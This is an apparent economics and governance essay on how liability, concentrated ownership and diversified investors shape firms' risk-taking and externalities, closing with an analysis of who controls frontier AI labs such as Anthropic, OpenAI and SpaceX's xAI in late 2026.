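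Even a small extension of liability can change the decision. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability, meaning they could lose their investment and roughly the same amount again. If the owner in the example could lose 200 instead of 100, the expected gain of 8 would become an expected loss of 2.

Liability does nothing about harm that courts don't make the company pay for. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, give the example of drug companies' aggressive marketing of opioids, where the costs of addiction and overdose can far exceed any legal liability.

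### A court ruling on toxic waste

Parent companies seem to respond to how much they can lose. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the worst sites cost an average of $43 million each. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay when its subsidiary can't. Courts in some regions already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed much less there.

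Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions. Where parents gained protection, plants' toxic releases to the ground rose by 5 to 9% relative to the other group over the next five years. Those plants also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15 to 17%. Output and employment did not clearly change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less prevention rather than more production.

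The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It was also larger where the parent was a listed company, and where executives' pay rose more with the volatility of the share price. The evidence is unusually good because companies didn't choose the ruling and Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent. But they measured pollution in pounds, and some chemicals do far more damage per pound than others.

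Companies may also structure themselves to use this protection. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, Lee and Bansal studied 7,400 American businesses in the 67 largest chemical groups. The motive implied by "hide" is hard to prove, since a group might keep a plant in a subsidiary only because the plant was already in one when the group bought it.

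### One fortune and a rare disaster

Concentrated wealth can make an owner refuse the project even with limited liability. An owner with logarithmic utility and 90% of their wealth in the company ends up with 1.18 times their wealth if the project succeeds and 0.1 times if it fails. The average change in utility is

$$0.9 \ln 1.18 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.08$$

so this owner refuses. Owners with less than about 68% of their wealth in the company accept. The richest founding families in the S&P 500, with an estimated 69% or more, would only just refuse.

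This protects outsiders only by accident, because the owner is avoiding personal ruin and would refuse whether the harm were 100 or 100,000. If the harm is ten times as large but one tenth as likely, society's expected loss hardly changes, but the average change in the owner's utility becomes +0.14, so they accept. Nuclear accidents fit this pattern of rare but very large harm, and a catastrophe caused by an AI system might too.

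An investor who owns shares in many companies may decide differently. Suppose the investor holds 1% of every listed company, and half of the harm falls on other listed companies. If the project fails, the investor loses 1 on the company and 5 on the others. On average, the investor gains 0.18 on the company and loses 0.6 on the others, a net loss of 0.42, and so wants the company to refuse the project. Any compensation the injured companies receive reduces this loss only slightly.

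| | 10% chance of harm of 1,000 | 1% chance of harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Society's average result | −82 | −80 |
| Sole owner who cares only about the average | Accepts (+8) | Accepts (+19) |
| Owner with 90% of their wealth in the company | Refuses | Accepts |
| Investor with 1% of every listed company | Refuses (−0.42) | Refuses (−0.31) |

The investor would still reject the project if the disaster were rarer and larger, but that decision depends on who is harmed. In the first column, the investor would accept the project if less than about 8% of the harm fell on listed companies. Harm to wildlife or self-employed people might barely affect the investor's portfolio.

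### Shareholders who own the whole market

*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) applies this reasoning to banks. In its example, a manager owns half of a bank worth $1 million. Diversified investors own the other half and $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning the bank $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying it. The bank's failure would lower all other share prices by 10%. The manager's expected gain is $100,000. The diversified investors have the same expected gain on the bank but an expected loss of $1 million on their other shares, for a net expected loss of $900,000.

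The bank's share price would nevertheless rise. An investor who sells the bank's shares gives up that gain and still loses money when other share prices fall. Buyers therefore pay for the bank's extra profit and ignore the damage elsewhere. So a manager who tries to maximise the share price works against most of the bank's shareholders.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) extends the argument to the whole economy. Diversified investors should want to limit any harm that one of their companies does to the others, and Condon thinks this explains why large investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions. They might also have done so to please clients or politicians, so their activism alone doesn't show that they were protecting their portfolios.

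Armour and Gordon doubt that investment funds will do much to restrain banks. Clients usually judge fund managers against one another, and a financial crisis hurts every manager. A manager who pays to restrain a bank also bears the whole cost, though competitors who hold the same shares benefit too. Armour and Gordon consider their case weaker outside banking, where the courts and the government can impose more of the cost on the company. BP, for example, had recorded charges of $42.7 billion for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill by 2013.

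A more basic problem is that diversified investors can't outvote a controlling shareholder. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, make this objection to the idea that index funds, which hold nearly the whole market, will reduce the harm companies do to one another. They found that the funds' environmental campaigns were concentrated in countries where companies have dispersed owners, but they also report that controlling shareholders are common among the largest energy and car companies.

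Investors and the public also have different interests. Schwarcz (2015), in *Misalignment*, argues that regulators have focused on aligning managers with investors, although much of the harm from the failure of an important financial company would fall on other people. Diversified ownership reduces this problem only to the extent that the harm falls on other companies the investors own.

### Private companies and listed ones

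Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predict that widely held companies will drift towards pollution even if most of their shareholders dislike it. If a board chooses a cleaner but less profitable method, a bidder can buy the company and switch back to the dirtier one. A single owner can refuse to sell and keep the cleaner method.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared listed and private companies using American environmental records from 2007 to 2016. After adjusting for industry, state, size, debt and other factors, independent private companies emitted about 33% less greenhouse gas than listed ones. They were also less likely to receive environmental penalties. Companies owned by private equity funds, which buy businesses to sell later at a profit, did not clearly differ from listed companies. Concentrated control alone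 therefore doesn't seem enough to reduce emissions.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Shive and Forster found a difference of about 8% when they compared individual facilities in the same data, and 72% among companies in a separate programme for large emitters. For electric utilities, they could adjust for power generated, which measures output better than revenue does. The difference there was about 17%, and roughly half of it disappeared when they also adjusted for the age of the generators. Newer generators might reflect an owner's concern for the environment, or just a younger company.

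Many of these private companies also have little in common with a founder's company. The most common type of private energy company was the cooperative, which its customers own. Customers who live near the power station are exposed to its pollution as well as sharing in its profits.

Among listed companies, emissions were no lower where the chief executive also chaired the board, or where the company had strong defences against takeovers. This counts against the idea that a secure and personally responsible leader will choose to pollute less. Emissions were about 7% lower for each additional board member, and about 10% lower for each additional 10% of the shares owned by mutual funds. The mutual fund result fits the argument about diversified owners, but the funds may have preferred to invest in cleaner companies.

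### Families and their neighbours

A family that values its name has reason to avoid polluting the town where it lives. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report their toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. Of these, 101 were family firms, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unsoiled Reputations*, which gives the threshold for a family firm as 5% of the votes.

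Family firms had a better environmental record, particularly at the local level. Having a relative as chief executive made no difference, so family ownership seems to have mattered more than family management. Among non-family firms, the record was worse when the chief executive owned more shares. Similarly, fines rose with the chief executive's stake in American penalty data. We would expect this pattern if managers save money by polluting and keep a larger share of the saving when they own more of the company.

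The local result supports the reputation explanation better than the Italian cartel cases did. In those cases, prominent family firms were hardly more law-abiding than obscure ones. Neighbours can notice pollution more easily than price-fixing. The same reasoning suggests a family may care less about carbon dioxide, which does no particular damage near the factory.

In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2024) studied carbon emissions at 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States. In the 2026 version of the paper, they used a language model to search for public signs that a controlling family cared about the environment: donations, advocacy, work with environmental groups, green investments and support for environmental policies. Companies whose families showed little concern emitted about 25% more than similar widely held companies,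 while those whose families showed strong concern emitted about the same amount.

Differences in emissions also seemed to depend on the cost of cutting them. Where cuts were probably cheap, companies with strongly concerned families emitted 10 to 24% less than widely held ones, but family companies emitted 20 to 50% more where cuts were probably expensive, regardless of how concerned the families were. Dyck and colleagues had to infer these costs from a company's country and industry, and they call the evidence suggestive. Their measure of concern may also miss families that avoid publicity.

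Other studies were more favourable to family firms. *Ethical correlates of family control* (2025) found better environmental performance at family firms across 22 European countries. An earlier version of the carbon study, *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (2024), found that family firms' emissions were no worse than those of widely held companies, and better in some settings. The reversal between versions is a reason to treat the 25% figure cautiously.

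Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. Dyck and colleagues report that Borsuk and co-authors found lower emissions at family firms between 2010 and 2019, but that about two thirds of the emissions figures in that study were estimates. If a heavily polluting company doesn't disclose its emissions and a data provider substitutes a typical figure for its industry, the company looks cleaner than it is. Dyck and colleagues used reported emissions from 2023 and 2024, when more than 80% of the companies outside the United States disclosed them. Their 2026 results are therefore more reliable, except for American companies, fewer than half of which disclosed their emissions even in 2024.

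#### Small stakes and clean air

The larger an owner's stake in a company, the more a cleaner factory costs them. Suppose a filter costs $10 million and gives each of a million residents cleaner air worth $100. A resident who owns the whole company would pay $10 million for a personal benefit of $100, while one who owns a millionth of it would pay $10 for the same benefit. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* uses this reasoning to predict that companies whose shareholders hold smaller stakes will pollute less.

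A controller with ten-vote shares and 10% of the company would still have to pay $1 million for $100 worth of cleaner air, so self-interest alone wouldn't lead them to cut pollution. But if the controller also cares about the other residents, cleaner air for them works like any other private benefit of control, and the smaller the controller's stake, the more of the company's money they will spend on it. A large gap between votes and ownership therefore makes a controller's views more important, because a founder can spend other shareholders' money on safety or on a risky personal project, depending on what they care about.

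### Injuries at work

Workplace injuries can harm people who had little say in the risk, because many workers can't judge how dangerous a job is or can't afford to refuse it. Employees aren't strictly outsiders, though, since they trade their work for pay, and those who know that a job is dangerous can ask for more money or leave.

Research on injuries covers financial owners more than founders. Shive and Forster cite Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), who found that workplace safety improved after private equity takeovers, and Bernstein and Sheen (2016), who found that restaurants' health records improved too. Shive and Forster point out that these owners may have improved safety because it was profitable. A restaurant loses business if it makes its customers ill, but a power station doesn't lose business by emitting carbon dioxide. This could explain why private equity owners improved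 safety but did not have lower emissions than listed companies.

A company's debts may also affect worker safety. Akey and Appel cite a 2016 study by Cohn and Wardlaw that linked financial distress to worse safety, presumably because a company short of cash puts off repairs and training. Founders borrow less than other chief executives, so their companies might be safer in bad years, but neither paper tests this.

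Concern for reputation may benefit neighbours more than employees. *Are Family Firms Really More Socially Responsible* (Cruz, Larraza-Kintana and colleagues, 2014) argues that family firms do better on social issues affecting people outside the company and worse on those affecting people inside it. But IESE, a Spanish business school, summarises research that found no significant difference between family firms and other firms, even in how they treated customers, communities and the environment.

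The closest evidence on founders comes from the American database discussed earlier, in which founder-led companies paid lower penalties and most violations were safety or environmental breaches. But that study doesn't compare injury rates, and a fine may depend as much on whether an inspector visits as on the danger to workers.

### Banks

A bank can harm outsiders just by failing. Armour and Gordon review studies which found that Continental Illinois's borrowers lost market value when the bank collapsed in 1984, and that borrowers from troubled Japanese banks invested less in the early 1990s. Liability does little to deter this harm because the bankruptcy that causes it also leaves the bank unable to pay damages. Courts also rarely award damages for purely financial losses that spread through the economy, and a government may rescue the bank to prevent such losses.

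Controlling shareholders don't appear to make banks safer, although owners of other kinds of company have reason to be cautious when most of their wealth is at stake. Armour and Gordon cite studies, including Laeven and Levine (2009), that associated having a controlling shareholder with greater risk-taking by banks before the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), which found larger losses during the crisis at banks whose chief executives had stronger incentives to raise the share price. These associations don't establish causation, because investors who like risk may choose to control risky banks.

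Debt is one reason banks could differ. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which 5 is the owners' money and 95 comes from insured depositors. A strategy has an 80% chance of gaining 5 and a 20% chance of losing 30. It loses 2 on average, but the owners can lose no more than 5, so they expect to gain 4 − 1 = 3. Insured depositors have little reason to check for this danger, whereas uninsured depositors might notice it and demand more interest or withdraw their money.

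Laeven and Levine also found that the effect of a banking rule depends on who owns the bank. The example shows how this could happen. If regulators make the owners put in 25 of their own money instead of 5, their expected gain of 3 becomes an expected loss of 1, and they give up the strategy. The rule would change nothing at a widely held bank whose manager had already rejected the strategy for fear of dismissal. Deposit insurance could likewise encourage risk at the first bank without affecting the second.

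A rule that works at the average bank may therefore fail at a bank with a dominant owner, or the reverse. In the example, raising the owners' stake from 5 to 15 would also achieve nothing, because they would still expect to gain 1. Regulators would need to know who makes the decisions and how much that person stands to lose.

Armour and Gordon propose making directors and senior executives personally liable if their negligence exposes an important bank to large losses. American courts once held bank directors to a stricter standard than other directors, partly to protect depositors. Under the proposal, they would be liable once the bank suffered large losses, even if it survived, because the government might prevent a bankruptcy. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of this solution. Directors can also be judgment-proof, since someone with $10 million can't pay for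 a $1 billion loss, although a billionaire founder could pay for much more of it.

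## Who controls the frontier AI labs in late 2026

Frontier AI labs differ widely in who makes the decisions and how much they stand to lose. Elon Musk can outvote all other shareholders combined at SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, while no single shareholder controls Microsoft. A non-profit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust appoints most of Anthropic's.

| Company | Controller | Share of votes | Share of cash-flow rights | Who appoints the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Legal duty beyond profit | Main source of money |
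|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 82.3% | About 42% | Musk | In effect, only Musk | No special duty | Satellite internet, launches, 2026 share sale |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 14% | Zuckerberg | In effect, only Zuckerberg | No special duty | Advertising |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | About 52% | At least 6% | Page and Brin | The board | No special duty | Advertising |
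| Anthropic | A trust and seven founders | Founders: about 60% of general votes | Founders: about 13% | Trust four seats, founders three | The board | Public benefit corporation | Customers, 2026 share sale |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Sole power over board seats | 26% | The foundation | The board | Public benefit corporation | Customers, private investors |
| Microsoft | Nobody | One vote per share | Widely spread | All shareholders | The board | No special duty | Software and cloud computing |
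| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% | About 84% | Liang | In effect, only Liang | No special duty | Liang's hedge fund |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet are rounded from 2025 filings, and the DeepSeek figure comes from 2025 press reports about Chinese company records. The Anthropic founders' shares are estimates.

### Ten-vote shares at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Musk was expected to hold 82.3% of the votes in SpaceX after it listed in June 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This figure is based on a sale of 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, plus all the extra shares that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed the size and price of the sale, and its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial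 Public Offering* (2026) reported that the banks bought all 83,333,333 extra shares. Without those shares, the filing put Musk's expected share of the votes at 82.4%.

Nearly all of Musk's votes come from shares that carry ten votes each. The holders of those shares elect a majority of the board on their own, and all shareholders vote together on the remaining directors. Musk has a majority in both votes. If he sold enough stock to lose his majority of the combined vote, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he held more than half of the ten-vote shares.

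SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Anyone who buys SpaceX shares is therefore investing in rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI lab, and can't block any of these businesses by vote. xAI was once a benefit corporation under Nevada law, with a duty to consider the public, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024.

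Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar, with a smaller stake. He has about 14% of the company and 61% of the votes, and is both chief executive and chairman. At Alphabet, Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes, so neither has control alone, but together they have a majority. Their ten-vote shares make up only about 6% of the company, which is enough for a majority because nearly half of Alphabet's shares carry no votes. Both also own some of those non-voting shares, which raises their cash-flow rights above 6%. They handed the chief executive's job to Sundar Pichai in 2019, but together they can still replace the directors who oversee him.

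### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. Two classes consist of a single share each, and those two shares determine who controls the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
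|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

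The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The general vote covers shareholder proposals and three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills the other four. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority can't be added together because they aren't shares of the same vote. Even if the founders win every general vote, the trust's directors still hold a majority of the board.

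This limits the power of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Four directors can dismiss him, and the founders can't replace those four at a shareholder meeting. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors.

The trust had not always used the power it held. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors in early October. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, and an investors' representative. With three directors on each side and Amodei able to break a tie, the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others until the trust filled its fourth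 seat.

The trustees choose their own successors. Each serves a one-year term that the others can renew indefinitely, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee of an appointment, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the rule.

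The four trustees Lichtenberg names come from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The founders helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier says the founders' role could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

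### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders who own the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not among them (Dina 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 55% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 55% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. Ordinary shareholders therefore almost never decide a question unless the founders are deadlocked.

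Four of the seven founders must agree while all remain, but two would be enough if only three were left. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then have the whole general vote and could elect three directors. The trust would keep its four seats, because its share has no expiry date.

Even then, shareholders would need time to change the board, which would become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. According to KSL, Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone not committed to its mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

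### How much of Anthropic the founders own

The seven founders each have about 240 million shares, or about 1.68 billion altogether. Calculating their percentage stake requires the total number of shares, but the published figures imply two different totals.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund. In October, Lichtenberg said this was about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, says the fund holds 6.5% of all stock after the listing, which implies a total of about 13 billion. The larger total probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those covered by options.

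| | 13 billion shares | 17 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' stake now | 12.9% | 9.9% |
| After giving away 80% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The smaller total fits better with the report in Dina (2026), *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, that each founder owned about 2% of Anthropic in September. It is also the right total for calculating votes, because unissued shares carry none. The often-quoted estimate of 10% is therefore somewhat low as a share of the stock now outstanding.

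The founders have more than 50.1% of the votes because their shares are Class A. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, Google 13.4% and the charitable fund 6.5%, and none of them can vote on general matters. That leaves at most 65.5% of the stock, or about 8.5 billion shares, in Class A. The founders hold about a fifth of those shares, which adds roughly 10 percentage points to their share of the total vote. If they all vote the same way, they have about 60% of the votes and 13% of the cash-flow rights, a wedge of 47 percentage points.

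Zuckerberg has almost exactly the same combination at Meta, but the two arrangements differ when founders give their shares away. Each Anthropic founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, though the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). After those gifts, the founders would have about 2.6% of the company and 52% of the votes. With the same stake, a founder who relied on ten-vote shares would have only about 21% of the votes, assuming the donated shares dropped to one vote each.

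Zuckerberg faced this problem too. In 2016, after he promised to give away nearly all his fortune, Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would have let him do so without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company abandoned the plan the following year.

According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's seven founders can give away 98% of their stock, more than they have pledged, and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would together own about 0.26% of Anthropic and bear about a quarter of a cent of each dollar it lost.

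### Who can overrule the trust

The Class E shares let employees vote on certain protections in the company's charter. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive only if the founders and a large part of the staff accepted it.

This may be new. In October, loops found nothing in the earlier charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, since the trust had to consent before its special share could be converted into ordinary stock. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, and Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' approval. Stockholders have therefore had some way to override the trustees since at least 2023. The listing may have moved part of that power from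 investors to staff.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and both its trust and its board work within that legal form. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company the stake they need to do so is worth at most $2 million, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83.

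### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI took the same legal form when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake and, separately, the power to appoint and remove every director. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake after the restructuring, about 27%, but had no right to choose the board.

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

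The foundation is less independent of the company than its legal structure suggests, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker notes two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

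Altman has much less formal protection than Musk or Zuckerberg. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left. They had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they lacked the support of the employees and investors the company needed. OpenAI's employees had no formal say, unlike the holders of Anthropic's Class E shares.

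Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was also preparing to list, in an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026. As a private company, it has to disclose much less than Anthropic or SpaceX. A prospectus would have to disclose the stakes held by its executives and largest shareholders, and describe any limits on the foundation's power over the board.

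### Suppliers with contracts instead of votes

A lab's suppliers may have a say over it even when its shareholders have none. Zinner estimates Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so those payments alone would take up roughly a year's revenue.

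The listing eased this pressure. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares to the public and, in a private sale, to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Investors can sell their shares to one another, but they can't ask Anthropic for the money back.

Part of the money came from earlier commitments. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, which reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted toward an earlier commitment to invest up to $5 billion as it delivered chips.

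None of the seven buyers got a general vote, but several have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The rights would matter most if revenue fell short, because a lab that can't pay for computing power has to negotiate with its supplier.

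Some of these companies also run competing labs. Alphabet, through Google, owns 13.4% of Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, lends to it and sells a rival model. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft can elect a director at Anthropic.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that has paid for the lab, so he has been its owner, manager and main investor at once. Meta and Alphabet pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, so their founders need less from outside investors than Anthropic's or OpenAI's leaders do.

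### How the labs fit the literature

Five of the seven companies have a founder CEO by Fahlenbrach's definition. Only Alphabet and Microsoft have hired one.

| Company | Closest form in the literature | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Lone-founder firm with dual-class shares | The lab is one part of a rocket and satellite company |
| Meta | Lone-founder firm with dual-class shares | Advertising pays for the lab |
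| Alphabet | Dual-class firm with a hired chief executive | Two founders must agree |
| Microsoft | Widely held firm | It owns a large stake in another lab |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted lone-founder firm | The founder's hedge fund has financed it |
| Anthropic | None | Founders win general votes, but a trust picks most directors |
| OpenAI | None | A non-profit picks every director |

Anthropic would nevertheless count as a family firm in many studies. Villalonga and Amit's definition requires only a founder on the board. Anthropic also meets their stricter test of having several relatives involved, since the chief executive and the president are brother and sister. It fails only the test that a later generation has taken over. But nothing in the charter lets the founders pass the Class F share to their children, and the trust would remain after the founders had gone, so including Anthropic in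 a sample of family firms would tell us very little about it.

The companies whose control most resembles OpenAI's are probably Danish companies controlled by charitable foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. Those votes come from a special class of shares, so Novo Nordisk is also a dual-class company, with a charity in control instead of a founder. A researcher could compare how OpenAI and these companies appoint their boards, but most of them, unlike OpenAI, don't have a founder as chief executive.

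A dataset of founder CEOs would include both Musk and Altman. Musk elects his own directors and owns about 42% of the company, while Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured, and a foundation can replace the directors he reports to.

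## What the evidence on risk and innovation says about AI labs

Each finding about founders, families and unequal voting rights depends on conditions that AI labs may not meet. The table gives a judgment on whether each finding applies to AI labs.

| Finding | Condition it rests on | Do AI labs meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with concentrated wealth avoid large risks | The owner has most of their wealth in the company and cares mainly about money | Often the first part, but the second is doubtful | Carries over in part |
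| Founders keep debt low | Missed payments could cost the founder control | Yes, but Anthropic has made huge fixed commitments | Carries over in part |
| Powerful founders widen the spread of results | One person can act without a second approval | At SpaceX, Meta and DeepSeek | Carries over there, in part elsewhere |
| Families give up money to keep control | Relatives expect to take over | No | Fails |
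| Unequal votes bring more innovation at first | Scarce funds, strong competition, a recent listing and inventive insiders | SpaceX and Anthropic meet more of these than Meta and Alphabet do | Carries over in part |

### Founders too rich to fear a loss

An owner with logarithmic utility and 90% of their wealth in a company would refuse a bet with equal chances of raising its value by 60% or cutting it by 50%. It seems odd to expect the same caution from Elon Musk, who would still have more money than he could spend if his SpaceX stake lost half its value. The stake was worth about $740 billion when SpaceX listed at a value of $1.77 trillion (Fortune, 2026).

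Under logarithmic utility, great wealth alone doesn't make an owner bolder, because only the share of wealth at stake matters. If Musk accepts gambles that a shopkeeper with the same share of wealth at stake would refuse, he must dislike proportional losses less than the shopkeeper does.

Economists measure dislike of risk by relative risk aversion, *R*. Someone with an *R* of 0 cares only about the average result, and under logarithmic utility everyone has an *R* of 1. Assuming *R* doesn't change with wealth, the owner with 90% at stake accepts the gamble only if *R* is below about 0.36.

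One reason *R* might fall with wealth is that everyone needs some minimum amount, *s*, to live on. If utility is the logarithm of wealth above that minimum, a person with wealth *W* has

$$R = \frac{W}{W - s}$$

With a minimum of $1 million, *R* is 2 for someone with $2 million and 1.01 for someone with $100 million, and it never falls below 1 at any level of wealth. Having plenty to live on therefore makes a billionaire no bolder than the logarithmic owner, who already refuses.

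Money may also stop mattering once a person can buy everything they want. Gains and losses then both matter less, so the founder's other aims decide whether they take a gamble. The owner with 90% at stake would accept the gamble if success also brought something they valued as much as 18% more wealth. On a fortune of $740 billion, that is about $130 billion. Someone who believes that AI will determine humanity's future might value success that much. But a founder whose main aim is to prevent a disaster might refuse a financially attractive gamble.

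The studies of owners' portfolios mostly cover unlisted European companies, so they don't settle how billionaires behave. They give some reason to expect that a founder who mainly wants to keep a fortune will be cautious, but only about gambles that threaten most of it. Mark Zuckerberg can lose a great deal on AI while advertising keeps Meta profitable.

### Little equity, or equity promised away

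The portfolio argument hardly applies to Sam Altman at OpenAI, since he received no shares when it restructured. Like a hired manager, he has more to fear from dismissal than from a fall in the share price. He has also joined the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to donate more than half of their fortunes (Pollard, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett*).

Anthropic's seven founders each had shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and have pledged to give away 80% of those shares. Donating shares would diversify what the founders keep, but not by much. Someone with 90% of their wealth in Anthropic who gave away 80% of their shares would still have 64% of their remaining wealth in the company, and would still refuse the original gamble.

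The pledge could matter more by changing what the money is for. One donor's gifts are usually small compared with the problem they address, so twice the money does roughly twice the good. A donor who reasons this way should accept any gamble with a positive expected gain. But all seven founders and the charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold the same stock. The pledged shares and the fund's shares were worth about $180 billion in total at the offer price. If Anthropic failed, the causes that depend on this money would all lose funding at once, so the donors have some reason for caution.

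The pledge is also voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported criticism that most people who signed the similar Giving Pledge had not yet followed through. A founder who privately expects to keep the shares has the same financial reasons for caution as before pledging.

### Plenty of cash and enormous commitments

In the earlier studies, founder CEOs borrowed about 12% less than other chief executives and held more cash relative to short-term bills. Anthropic also holds a lot of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion in cash in October 2026, before it listed, almost twice the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September.

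Anthropic's total commitments are about $900 billion, while the whole company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, explains that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others and cut off access to computing power. These contracts therefore create much of the danger that founders avoid by not borrowing.

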